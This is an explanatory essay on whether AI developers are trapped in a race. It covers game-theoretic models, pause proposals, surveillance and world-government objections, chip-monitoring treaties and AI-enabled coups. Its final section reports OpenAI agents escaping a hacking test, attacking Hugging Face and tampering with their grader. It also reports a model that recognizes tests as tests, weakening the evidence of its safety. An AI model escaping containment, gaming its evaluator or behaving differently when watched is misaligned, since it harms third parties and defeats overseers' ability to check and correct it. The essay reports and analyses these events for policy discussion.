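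People also follow norms they don't personally care about. Grace gives the example that hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even among those who think they look better than modern ones. Another is political correctness, which people enforce partly because they fear criticism for not enforcing it. The same mechanism sustains the terrible rule about electric shocks in Alexander's imaginary country, but it could equally sustain a useful rule once enough people expected others to enforce it.

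Similar laws could also spread between countries without a central agreement, if governments have similar reasons to fear machines they can't control. Grace suggests that a country worried about its rivals has more options than it thinks. If only fear of China keeps the United States from regulating AI, China could propose a joint slowdown and expect the Americans to accept.

She rejected Alexander's worry about betraying friends. She argued that many AI researchers agree the risk is serious, and most of them presumably don't want to destroy the world, so people who ask for caution are acting in the researchers' interest. She accepted that companies might respond badly, but said people should call that a risk of punishment, because "defection" implies that the companies have a right to go on.

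Critics also told her that a slowdown would gain only a year or two. She thought that could be worth a lot, since international politics and public opinion can change quickly, as opinion did in February 2020, at the start of the pandemic. She also doubted that the delay would be so short, because regulation and public distaste have often held technologies back for much longer.

### Arms races and suicide races

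Grace answers the case for staying ahead most directly with a set of simple games. Two players have ten units each. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds while the other doesn't takes everything the other has. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything, whoever does it. The table gives one player's average gain or loss.

| What a player and the rival do | No chance of doom | 50% chance | Certain doom |
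|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player builds, rival holds back | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Player holds back, rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

With no chance of doom, the game is an arms race in the form of a prisoner's dilemma. If doom is certain, neither player has any reason to build, and Grace calls the game a suicide race. At a 50% chance of doom, each player does best by copying the other, as in a stag hunt.

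With her payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom is below 45% and a stag hunt when it is between 45% and 90%. In the stag hunt, a player should hold back only if they are sure enough that the other will, and the confidence they need falls as doom becomes more likely. They need to be more than 80% sure when the chance of doom is 50%, but 29% is enough when it is 70%.

The researchers Grace had surveyed gave a median chance of 5% to 10% that AI would wipe out humanity, which is well within the range where the game is an arms race. But she points out that the payoffs are invented and that human extinction is far more than ten times as bad as paying for a research program. At a 10% risk, the game becomes a stag hunt if extinction is more than eight times as bad as losing everything to the rival.

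Making doom worse makes a joint slowdown more attractive, but it never gives a player a reason to hold back alone, because doom is equally likely whether one player builds or both do. The games therefore keep the premise that both arguments share.

Grace's next model drops that assumption. Two developers, Alice and Bob, each divide their effort between safety and speed, and some of the safety work also helps the other side. In her example, Bob puts everything into speed. Alice can race him and have a 50% chance of winning, or spend all her effort on safety and certainly lose. An unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of leaving the world stuck with a mediocre future. Bob is also less wise than Alice, so even if his AI is safe, he has a 5% chance of wasting the opportunity.

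Alice should still let Bob win, because half of her safety work reaches him, which cuts the chance of a bad outcome from 14% to 7%. Letting him win raises his chance of victory from 50% to 100%, but his poor judgement then adds only about 2.5 percentage points of risk.

By the same rough calculation, Alice should race if less than about 18% of her safety work would reach Bob. The case for staying in front is therefore weaker when reckless developers copy what careful ones learn. Grace wanted to show that a situation that sounds like a reason to race may not be one, and she didn't claim that her numbers were right.

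### The letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, three months after Grace's article, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public pause that outsiders could verify, with all the key developers taking part, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. About 30,000 people signed, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They were asking for a coordinated slowdown, though many critics replied as though they had asked one company or country to stop alone.

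Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the institute, defended the letter on Lex Fridman's podcast the following month. He blamed Moloch, saying that many leaders of AI companies were decent people who would like to slow down, but that commercial pressure prevented any of them from doing it alone. He hoped public pressure would help them stop together.

Tegmark also called AI development a suicide race, in which everyone loses if anyone's machine gets out of control. This doesn't quite fit the trap he described. In Grace's version of a suicide race, nobody is trapped, because a company certain that its AI would destroy the world would gain nothing by building it. Both descriptions can be true only if the companies think the danger is real but they have a decent chance of surviving it, or if they disagree with Tegmark about the danger.

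Tegmark applied the argument to countries in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a reply to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a coalition of democracies seek a clear lead in AI. Amodei's proposal is a national version of the case for staying in front. Tegmark argued that China would then race as well and that both sides would cut corners on safety. He mainly objects to the premise that AI would be safe enough if careful people were in charge of it, because people who are racing may not stay careful.

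Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who makes videos about science, brought Moloch to a wider audience in a 2023 TED talk about competition in AI. One of her examples was photo filters that make people look better. People who use them get more attention, so others use them to keep up, and people end up feeling worse about their real faces. She hoped that AI companies would compete on safety, not just speed. Such competition would need no treaty, but it can work only if customers, investors or governments can tell which company is safer and reward it.

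No major company announced a pause in response to the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5, so it might have complied without changing much. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded an AI company, xAI, the same year.

The letter did draw a lot of attention to the idea of slowing down. At the end of May, hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The letter may have made it easier for them to speak. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also startled the public in the same months, so nobody can say how much of the change in mood was due to the letter.

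### Different kinds of pause

In September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI, hosted a debate on pausing AI development. Alexander reviewed it the next month in *Pause For Thought*. The organizers couldn't find anyone to argue for a plain six-month pause, even though many participants had signed the letter. He concluded that people had signed the letter as a compromise, to show support for something else.

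A short pause had two main problems. Computer chips would keep improving during it, so companies might make one sudden jump at the end instead of advancing gradually. Gradual progress gives them more chances to find and fix faults. Participants would also lose part of their lead over anyone who ignored the pause. However, researchers would get six more months to work on safety.

In a "surgical" pause, the leading developer would wait until it was about to build something dangerous, then stop for slightly less time than its lead. In Alexander's example, the West is two years ahead of China and pauses for 1.9999 years. This is an exception to the shared premise, because a developer can safely slow down alone for as long as its lead lasts. But it would have to know how big its lead was and recognize the dangerous moment in advance. A pause might also encourage the developer that is behind to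 speed up, as in the Subversion world described by Roussel and colleagues. And a developer that plans to use its lead to pause later has a reason to race for a bigger lead now.

Supporters of a "regulatory" pause wanted to stop AI development until governments had set up an agency to inspect the most powerful systems. Alexander thinks regulators usually prevent the harm they are watching for, but also prevent much else. He says that since the United States set up its Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, it has had no major nuclear accident and has built almost no new nuclear plants.

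The participants disagreed about the precedents. Gerald Monroe thought nuclear weapons showed that a pause was impossible, since several countries built them anyway. David Manheim thought treaties had limited how many countries did so, and pointed out that governments had also banned the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Companies could replace those chemicals fairly cheaply, but nobody has a safer substitute for superintelligence that would do everything its developers hope for.

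In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose argued against a pause. She expected the researchers who cared least about safety to work for laboratories in countries that hadn't paused, sometimes remotely. She also expected laboratories bound by the pause to look for legal loopholes, and governments outside it to take advantage of it by investing more. Each of these would let development continue despite an agreement. She would also have opposed an agreement that prevented them, because she feared the power a world authority would need to enforce it.

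### How Alexander changed his mind

Alexander ended his review willing to consider a surgical or regulatory pause. He wanted a strong one if other countries would join and a weaker one if they wouldn't. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%, but he also feared never building it. He thought that without AI, people would more likely than not be dead within a century, perhaps from engineered diseases, or heading for social collapse. He therefore preferred short pauses to a permanent ban.

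Alexander also noticed that many arguments against a pause were not arguments against negotiating one. A government could draft a treaty and sign it only if enough others did. If China refused, the United States would have lost little. This greatly weakens the case for keeping the lead, which is strongest when seeking an agreement means giving it up. Talks could still do some harm if they created political pressure to sign a bad treaty, but he thought this unlikely.

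In November 2025, he argued in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that some caution would barely narrow the American lead. He estimated that the safety laws then under discussion in the United States would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and the next round of proposals perhaps another 1%. The United States had about ten times as much computing power as China. With costs 2% higher, an American company that could have trained a model ten times the size of China's best could still train one about 9.8 times the size. He thought selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage far more, to about two to one.

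His estimate covers publishing safety policies, protecting whistleblowers and testing models for dangerous abilities. Stopping development would be a far greater burden. But if he is right about these measures, a developer can adopt them without any agreement with its competitors, and the claim that nobody can be careful alone is too broad.

By March 2026 Alexander was defending a joint pause. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is an imaginary conversation in which one person proposes that the United States and China pause together and inspect each other's data centers. The other keeps replying that China would win if America paused alone. Alexander insists that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. After readers complained, he wrote in *Open Thread 427* that good objections to a joint pause exist, and that he was annoyed because people so rarely raise them.

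He later found some people who did want one. Mowshowitz, who had answered the Moloch essay in 2019, describes the dispute in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. "SURA", short for stopping unilaterally and raising awareness, is Alexander's name for the view that careful companies should stop and their employees should quit, whatever their rivals do. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander still considers a global pause the best plan but doubts it will happen. If it doesn't, Alexander wants careful people inside the leading companies, and he thinks SURA would drive them out. Mowshowitz replies that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to carry on.

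In 2022, Alexander thought a deal with China was too hard to plan around, but by 2026 he thought it was worth seeking. Throughout, he believed that if no deal comes, the world is safer with careful developers in front. Mowshowitz thinks the practical gap between them is smaller than it looks. The gap still matters to someone deciding whether to quit a job at an AI company, since Alexander's fallback plan needs many such people to stay.

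### Whether AI development is a trap at all

Everyone in this debate who describes a trap assumes that the developers would rather not race. In a 2023 article for Time, Grace questioned the comparison with an arms race. She argued that a country can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI. She compared AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully. But one person thinks that Bob might run and that he could run more carefully himself, so he runs, which may drown everyone.

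The comparison shows why going first can be foolish, but it doesn't quite rule out a trap, because the runner may be right that Bob is about to run. In that case, waiting helps only if two runners are more likely to break the ice than one. The analogy doesn't specify whether they are, and much of the argument about AI leaves the same question open.

Another point in Grace's article is harder to answer. Most people hardly care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but the companies' researchers and investors may care very much, because they want money or fame. They would get most of the reward for winning, while everyone shares the danger. If they know this and still prefer the race to a pause, they aren't in a coordination failure with each other. They are more like a factory that pollutes a river used by other people. A voluntary agreement among the companies wouldn't help much, and the public would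 have to demand a law.

Alexander also questioned the idea of an AI race in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023). A few inventors got rich from electricity and cars, but every developed country now has both. He thinks AI would be different only if it could improve itself so fast that a six-month lead became a lead of centuries overnight. Safety would matter most in that case, because the developer would have no time to find mistakes. In his view, people contradict themselves when they say that AI is an ordinary technology and also that there is no time for safety because America must win.

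That is a good argument against using both claims at once, but it doesn't rule out a race. Companies can compete hard for ordinary profits without anyone winning forever, as carmakers did. Alexander also accepts that a modest lead could decide a badly timed war, which is enough to worry a government.

A more basic dispute later took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post called *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* ("AGI" means artificial general intelligence.) One side said that talk of Moloch makes a simple disagreement sound mysterious, when some people think AI is very dangerous and the people building it don't. The other side said that even people who fear AI feel forced to keep building it, because they expect somebody worse to build it if they stop.

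There is evidence for both. Alexander quoted Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, as calling warnings about human extinction irresponsible, and someone who believes that could choose to build AI without being trapped into it. But the heads of three leading companies signed the statement of May 2023, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had talked about pausing when superintelligence was close. According to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode from the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, OpenAI revised its safety rules in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. A company might write such a rule because it was afraid of falling behind or because it wanted an excuse to relax its requirements.

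The two sides may be describing different people in the same industry. One confident developer is enough to put pressure on several frightened ones. In that case, a promise from the frightened developers wouldn't stop the confident one. It would stop only if it changed its mind or a law required it to.

What companies do when their circumstances change would tell observers more than what their leaders say:

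- If a company's lead grows and it uses the extra time for safety work, it was probably racing out of fear. If it keeps going at full speed, it probably thinks the risk is small or wants the prize.
- If new evidence of danger appears while its rivals carry on as before, a company that had simply underestimated the risk should slow down, but a trapped one may not.
- If a rival stops and lets inspectors confirm it, a trapped company should stop too. One that disagrees about the danger would take the opportunity to get ahead.
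- A trapped company should be willing to pay for verification before any pact exists, for instance by letting outsiders monitor its own computers. Saying that it would stop if everyone else did costs it nothing while it expects them to refuse.

A better survey could also help. In 2022, Grace surveyed more than 550 AI researchers, and nearly half gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. This shows that fear is common in the field, but not whether the fearful would stop if they were sure everyone else would too. An anonymous survey of the people who decide how fast the leading companies go could cover both questions. Respondents who gave a high risk and said they would stop if the others did would be the ones caught in a coordination failure.

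## 2019 to 2025: the objection that the idea justifies state control

If every free competition ends in ruin, some authority has to stop the competitors. If only some of them agreed to hold back, the rest would overtake them, so the authority has to cover everyone. Such an authority would be a singleton, and a tyrannical one might last forever. Some critics conclude that Alexander must be wrong about competition. Others think the argument shows what a pause in AI would require, or where fear of disaster leads.

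Alexander himself wrote that someone with a god's-eye view could coordinate everything perfectly, "but then you risk Stalin". He noted that the United States handles the problem by dividing power among several levels and branches of government, while Saudi Arabia puts one man in charge. He called the choice a really hard problem, but chose the Gardener by the end of the essay.

The argument is flawed because an authority could cover all the competitors without controlling everything they do. The King of the Lake, for example, has to reach all thousand farms but only has to check their filters. The power needed to slow AI development therefore depends on what someone would have to check, and how closely.

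### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a drawn ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one only through luck.

In his main example, Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a battery, metal and glass were enough, a government could close every physics department and still fail to keep the secret. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever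 the penalty, which would be at least 8,000 people today.

His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's people, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

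- States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when national security is at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody has good grounds to be confident that it is false.

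He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to guard against a danger like the easy bomb. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer. If the software flags something suspicious, an officer would look at the video and could send police or a drone. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

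Bostrom thinks an arms race needs a different remedy. He imagines a weapon that strongly rewards whichever state strikes first, though every state would be better off if none did. Making citizens wear cameras wouldn't help much, because the states themselves are the danger. He says better surveillance at home might make treaties easier to verify, but he thinks it could just as well make conflict worse, since the bloodiest wars depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their people. Such a world needs an institution that can order every state to give up the weapon and inspect them all. He names AI among the technologies that might create this kind of problem.

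So the part of the paper that alarms people most would become relevant if anyone could build a catastrophic AI at home, but it has little to do with a race among a few AI developers.

Bostrom's warnings about these powers are brief because he considers the dangers well known. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views. A world government would be a single point of failure, and a bad one could become permanent, just as a bad singleton could. He would still consider building the surveillance system early and leaving it mostly switched off, since treaties can take decades to negotiate while a new danger might appear within days. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that someone might fully activate it. One safeguard would be to require several independent parties to approve its use.

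The paper gives only a *pro tanto* reason for such powers, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. Bostrom recommends starting with narrow measures, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories. Many people missed this. After he gave a TED talk on the subject, the Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell* ran the headline "Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor", although he had told the newspaper that he "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and that the risks were massive. In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critic of the proposal admitted having been sloppy on the same point.

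Bostrom's remark about superpowers is more troubling than the necklace. He says that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a rescue plan on everyone else. He isn't recommending this, but it means that the need to prevent disaster is not by itself a reason to prefer a treaty to a conquest.

### Carlsmith on wanting to rule the universe

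In *When "Yang" Goes Wrong* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for the source of the problem. He uses "yang" to mean the drive to control things and "yin" to mean the willingness to let them be. He criticizes the outlook behind the Moloch metaphor but shares much of it, including the fear that AI might escape human control.

Carlsmith thinks that Alexander "will risk Stalin, at least substantially", and that Yudkowsky often seems willing to do the same. Yudkowsky believes that somebody has to use AI to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example, which he says he doesn't advocate, is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Carlsmith asks what else a person with that much power could do.

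He sees a very abstract picture behind both plans, in which an agent is just a set of values plus some amount of power. In this picture, any capable agent seeks power, and an AI that takes over the universe does wrong only because it has the wrong values. People who think this way can condemn the AI for being grabby and relentless while hoping that someone who shares their values will grab everything first.

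The picture also weakens an ordinary reason for letting someone else govern. A voter might want Lincoln to be president because Lincoln is wiser than the voter. If AI could make any president as wise as Lincoln, candidates would differ only in their values, and most people trust their own values most.

Carlsmith thinks this leaves out much of what people have learned about power. Many who seek power enjoy it for its own sake, whatever reasons they give. Partly in response to rulers like Stalin, people developed traditions of individual rights, pluralism, and checks and balances. Unlike these traditions, the Gardener plan assumes that someone can pick out a good ruler in advance, and nobody could remove a Gardener whose values turned out to be slightly wrong.

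He treats the need for a single ruler as an open empirical question. The answer depends partly on how badly good values do in competition, how well very intelligent agents would cooperate, and how much those agents want. An agent that gains little from a second galaxy has little reason to fight for one, so several such agents might live side by side indefinitely.

Carlsmith doesn't say which risks of tyranny are worth taking, but he is fairly comfortable with regulation. He thinks that building biological weapons in a basement should be illegal, that regulating nuclear weapons is fine, and that if the same logic applies to AI, people should follow it. A person can therefore distrust the Gardener and still support a binding limit on AI.

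Accelerationists distrust the Gardener too. One of them, Nick Land, wrote a post taking Moloch's side against Elua, the gentle god at the end of Alexander's essay. Carlsmith replies that worshipping strength wherever it leads means worshipping it when it puts people in prison camps. He thinks very few accelerationists would go as far as Land. The more reasonable ones predict that technology and markets will produce a flourishing world if people leave them alone. They disagree with Alexander about where competition leads, and evidence could settle that disagreement.

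### The police state and the leaky pause

In September 2023, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting organization Epoch AI, applied the objection to an AI pause with no end date. His essay *The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause* was part of the Effective Altruism Forum's debate on pausing AI. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so each year a developer needs less money and equipment to train a model of a given ability. A government enforcing an indefinite pause could begin by watching a few huge data centers, but it would later have to watch small ones and eventually perhaps private computers. Barnett feared that a permanent ban would need something like a global police state and would also deprive people of the cures and wealth that AI could have brought.

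Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* reports that Bostrom has a similar concern. He lists ways a pause could go wrong, including secret development, militarization, cheating on agreements, and a temporary halt that becomes permanent.

Nora Belrose opposed pauses in general. She expected some development to continue despite a pause, and she feared any world authority strong enough to prevent that. She also argued that researchers learn to make AI safe by experimenting on the most capable models, so a pause would deprive them of the models they most need to study.

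Together, Barnett and Belrose present a dilemma in which a pause is either leaky or tyrannical. But a leaky pause can still delay a dangerous model. Suppose that such a model takes three months to train on 100,000 chips, and that a treaty leaves a secret project with only 1,000. The project would need 25 years to train it. It could finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms before starting. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, the secret project could finish about four years into the pause. If the treaty also slowed research, so that each halving took two years, the project would need about nine years.

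The chip counts are invented, but the calculation shows that Barnett's argument is strong against a permanent pause. Such a pause can't tolerate the cheating that a pause of a few years could, and inspections would have to become more intrusive as the technology got cheaper. Belrose's point about experiments applies even to a short pause, but it is weaker against an agreement that stops developers from building larger models and still lets researchers study existing ones.

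### World government as the greater danger

Robin Hanson objects to world government itself. His 2018 blog post *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* compares it to a person whose mood changes every month and who would die in any month when it turned suicidal. To live to 83, that person would need a thousand months in a row without a suicidal mood. Even with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a mood each month, the person would have a 37% chance of living that long. Hanson thinks a world divided among rivals is safer because no single rival can act for everybody. He has also suggested that a world government might forbid settlements around other stars because it would lose control over them.

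His argument works well for mistakes that harm only those who make them. Suppose that each of ten independent states has a 10% chance per century of falling under a terrible ideology. The chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion, while a single world state would have a 10% chance. But suppose that each state has a 10% chance of building something that kills everyone. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 65%, while a single world state would still have a 10% chance. Tyranny is the first kind of mistake and uncontrolled superintelligence would be the second, so someone who fears both has reason to want many governments and a common rule about superintelligence.

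Hanson also doubts much of the usual case for fearing AI. Carlsmith describes him as accusing people who worry about it of treating AIs as an alien "other" and of wanting too much control over the values of the future. Hanson has proposed addressing the danger of an AI that suddenly improves itself and escapes by making developers legally liable and requiring them to carry insurance. This needs courts and insurers but no world authority, but a developer in a country without such a law could ignore it.

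Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, gave four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025. According to press reports based on recordings, he expected the Antichrist to gain power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising peace and safety, which would lead frightened people to accept a world government. Thiel said that the Antichrist of earlier centuries would have been an evil scientist, but today's would be someone who wants to stop science. He named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of this type. Thiel mainly opposes world government, and he opposes slowing technology largely because he thinks it leads there.

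Thiel doesn't deny that technology could cause a catastrophe. He and Bostrom describe the same two dangers but differ over which is closer. Governments have used fear to gain power, as the United States did with surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the Cold War is evidence against the rest of Thiel's prediction. Everyone in the northern hemisphere lived for decades under the threat of nuclear war, and scientists and diplomats proposed international control of atomic energy, yet no world state emerged. Bostrom uses the same history to argue that governments coordinate too little even when they are terrified.

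In a June 2025 interview with Thiel, Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* suggested that an Antichrist might find Palantir's tools useful. The remark is awkward for Thiel, and it also points to a gap in his argument, because a government can acquire the means of total surveillance even if nobody slows AI down.

### A Swiss village and its cows

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of people escaping traps like the one on the lake without a ruler. Such cases show that a ruler isn't the only way out, and Ostrom later shared the Nobel prize in economics for her work. Many of her readers had believed that a shared resource would be ruined unless its users divided it into private plots or a state took charge of it.

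One of her cases is Törbel, a village of about 600 people in the Swiss Alps. Its families own their fields privately but share the high summer pastures, as the herdsmen do in Garrett Hardin's story. In 1483 the villagers signed an agreement on managing the land. A rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows up the mountain than they can feed through the winter. Since winter fodder comes from a family's own fields, nobody can gain by buying more cows each spring. A local official counts the animals and fines anyone who sends too many, keeping half the fine. The families divide the summer's cheese according to the number of cows, so they have a reason to get the count right. The pastures have stayed productive for centuries.

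Ostrom compared lasting arrangements like this one with ones that had failed and found that the lasting ones tended to meet eight conditions. AI developers meet few of them fully.

| Ostrom's condition | Do AI developers meet it? |
|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends | Partly. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, but new ones can enter |
| The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit share the costs | Not yet. Nobody knows which limit on training would be safe |
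| Most of those affected by the rules can help to change them | No. Most people in danger work for no AI company |
| Monitors are users themselves or answer to them | Hardly at all between rival countries |
| Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences | Possible for minor breaches, useless after a catastrophe |
| People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Within a country, through its courts, but not between rivals |
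| Governments let the users organize themselves | Partly. Competition law may forbid companies to agree on a slowdown |
| Small groups belong to larger ones that handle wider problems | Only in part. Binding rules mostly stop at the border |

The small number of AI developers helps, since a handful of companies can watch each other more easily than a thousand fish farmers can. But Ostrom deliberately limited her study to renewable resources whose users could harm one another but not do major harm to outsiders, which excludes the sort of problem that AI presents. If Törbel's families overgraze a pasture, they suffer for it and can change the rule the next summer. In a 1999 article in *Science*, she and her colleagues warned that global problems are harder partly because people have only one planet to experiment with.

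Törbel is therefore a counterexample to the general claim that only an all-powerful ruler can end a tragedy of the commons, but it is weak evidence that AI companies could manage by themselves. The village also had some government, since an official could fine people and the wider state accepted his right to do so.

### How much monitoring a slowdown would need

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is a better comparison for rival countries. Its inspectors check nuclear material in almost every country, but they have no army and can't tax anyone or write laws on other subjects. The treaty has helped to keep the number of nuclear states to nine. It didn't stop North Korea, which withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

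A treaty on AI could monitor chips the way nuclear treaties monitor uranium, because large training runs need thousands of specialized chips that only a few factories can make. Yonadav Shavit described a possible system in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a compact record of the model it was training. Developers would document how they trained their models, and inspectors would check a sample of chips against this documentation. Governments would also track chip sales to prevent secret stockpiling. The system wouldn't cover ordinary people's computers and phones.

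Inspectors wouldn't need to look at every chip. If a forbidden training run used 1% of a country's declared chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling declared chips wouldn't reveal any that the country has hidden, which is why tracking sales matters.

This is much less intrusive than the freedom tag, but it has not reassured everyone. In a discussion headed *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State*, a commenter quoted someone working on AI policy who saw no plausible future after AGI without either global surveillance or globally centralized power. The commenter also described Shavit's paper as closer to a research project than its supporters admit. The second complaint is fair, since the system depends on chip features that developers would have to build and protect from tampering by governments.

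Stricter proposals would require much more monitoring. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Inspectors would monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars, and a university department could own that many. At typical efficiency, they would take about five years to reach the training limit, which leaves a wide margin in case algorithms improve or cheats combine several small groups.

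The draft would also restrict research into more efficient ways of training AI. This would limit what scientists may investigate and publish, while chip inspections mostly affect companies with data centers. No other measure in these proposals comes as close to the control over ideas that Thiel and Belrose fear. Without the restriction, though, monitoring would have to spread to smaller and smaller computers, as Barnett predicted.

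Monitoring compliance is also separate from using force to ensure it. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center with an airstrike. That would not require a new world government, since several countries already have the aircraft, but it could start a war. Supporters of a narrow treaty can truthfully say that it would give an international body little power, but they still have to explain what member countries would do to a nuclear-armed country that broke it.

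### How a race can produce a single ruler

In Alexander's account, a race to superintelligence can itself concentrate power, although critics of a pause often treat competition as the alternative. The race can end with one machine that permanently suppresses all its rivals, and whoever controls that machine would be the world state that Thiel dreads. Nobody would have negotiated its powers or agreed to its values beforehand.

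Races have also concentrated power in more ordinary ways. Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would build one first. Bostrom notes that they kept working after Germany's defeat. Many of them later supported international control of atomic energy, but he says they had little influence because the government had taken over nuclear policy. A government that believed it was in a race for superintelligence would have similar reasons to take control of AI companies and keep their work secret.

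Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a more direct route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers and officials who will obey, and some of them may refuse. AI systems that could do the same jobs might obey a single person, either openly or because they were secretly trained to. The danger grows if a few people have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's, and a company or government gains that access by winning a race.

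A badly designed slowdown could have the same effect. Alexander once said he would accept a law allowing only three companies to do advanced research. That law would make those three very powerful, and companies have an interest in rules that shut out newcomers. Bostrom's safeguard for surveillance might help if a treaty required inspectors from several rival countries to agree before anyone could see sensitive data or restart a halted project. The United States and China could each still refuse the other's demands under such a treaty, but the loser might not be able to if one of them won the race outright.

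## 2026: AI companies ask for a joint slowdown

Until 2026, the claim that no AI developer can slow down alone rested mostly on models, analogies and a few company policies. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else. Their chief executives also said the industry needed to slow down together.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Evidence for the claim came in February, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous models. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's safety rules had contained a similar exception since 2025.

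Anthropic's new rule resembles the "surgical" pause that Alexander discussed in 2023, in which a developer pauses only as long as its lead lasts. If two companies are tied, such a rule makes neither stop, even though the models predict some of the worst corner-cutting in that situation.

Anthropic also pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the programmer's blog Tech Trenches, dismisses this as a pledge the company would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse.

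### What the companies stopped

In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test of their hacking skills. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering a slowdown, says hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the system grading them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

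OpenAI and Anthropic held back several kinds of work over the following months:

| Company | When | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Announced 31 August | Its riskier training exercises and outside hacking tests | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI | From 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
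| OpenAI | Reported 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |
| Anthropic | Announced 30 November | The first stage of training its next generation of models | At least six weeks |

None of these was a full stop. During its August pause, OpenAI kept training and testing at a smaller scale to check its new safeguards, according to "OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности" in the Russian magazine *Profile*. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most capable models would take about 20% as much computing power as the models used. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the article appeared.

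In early September, OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Rodriguez (2026), the host of the 80,000 Hours episode on slowing AI, says safety testers had told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. The model could recognize about half of the tests as tests, so its good behavior in them was weak evidence of safety. OpenAI paid for extra time, then released the model without an answer.

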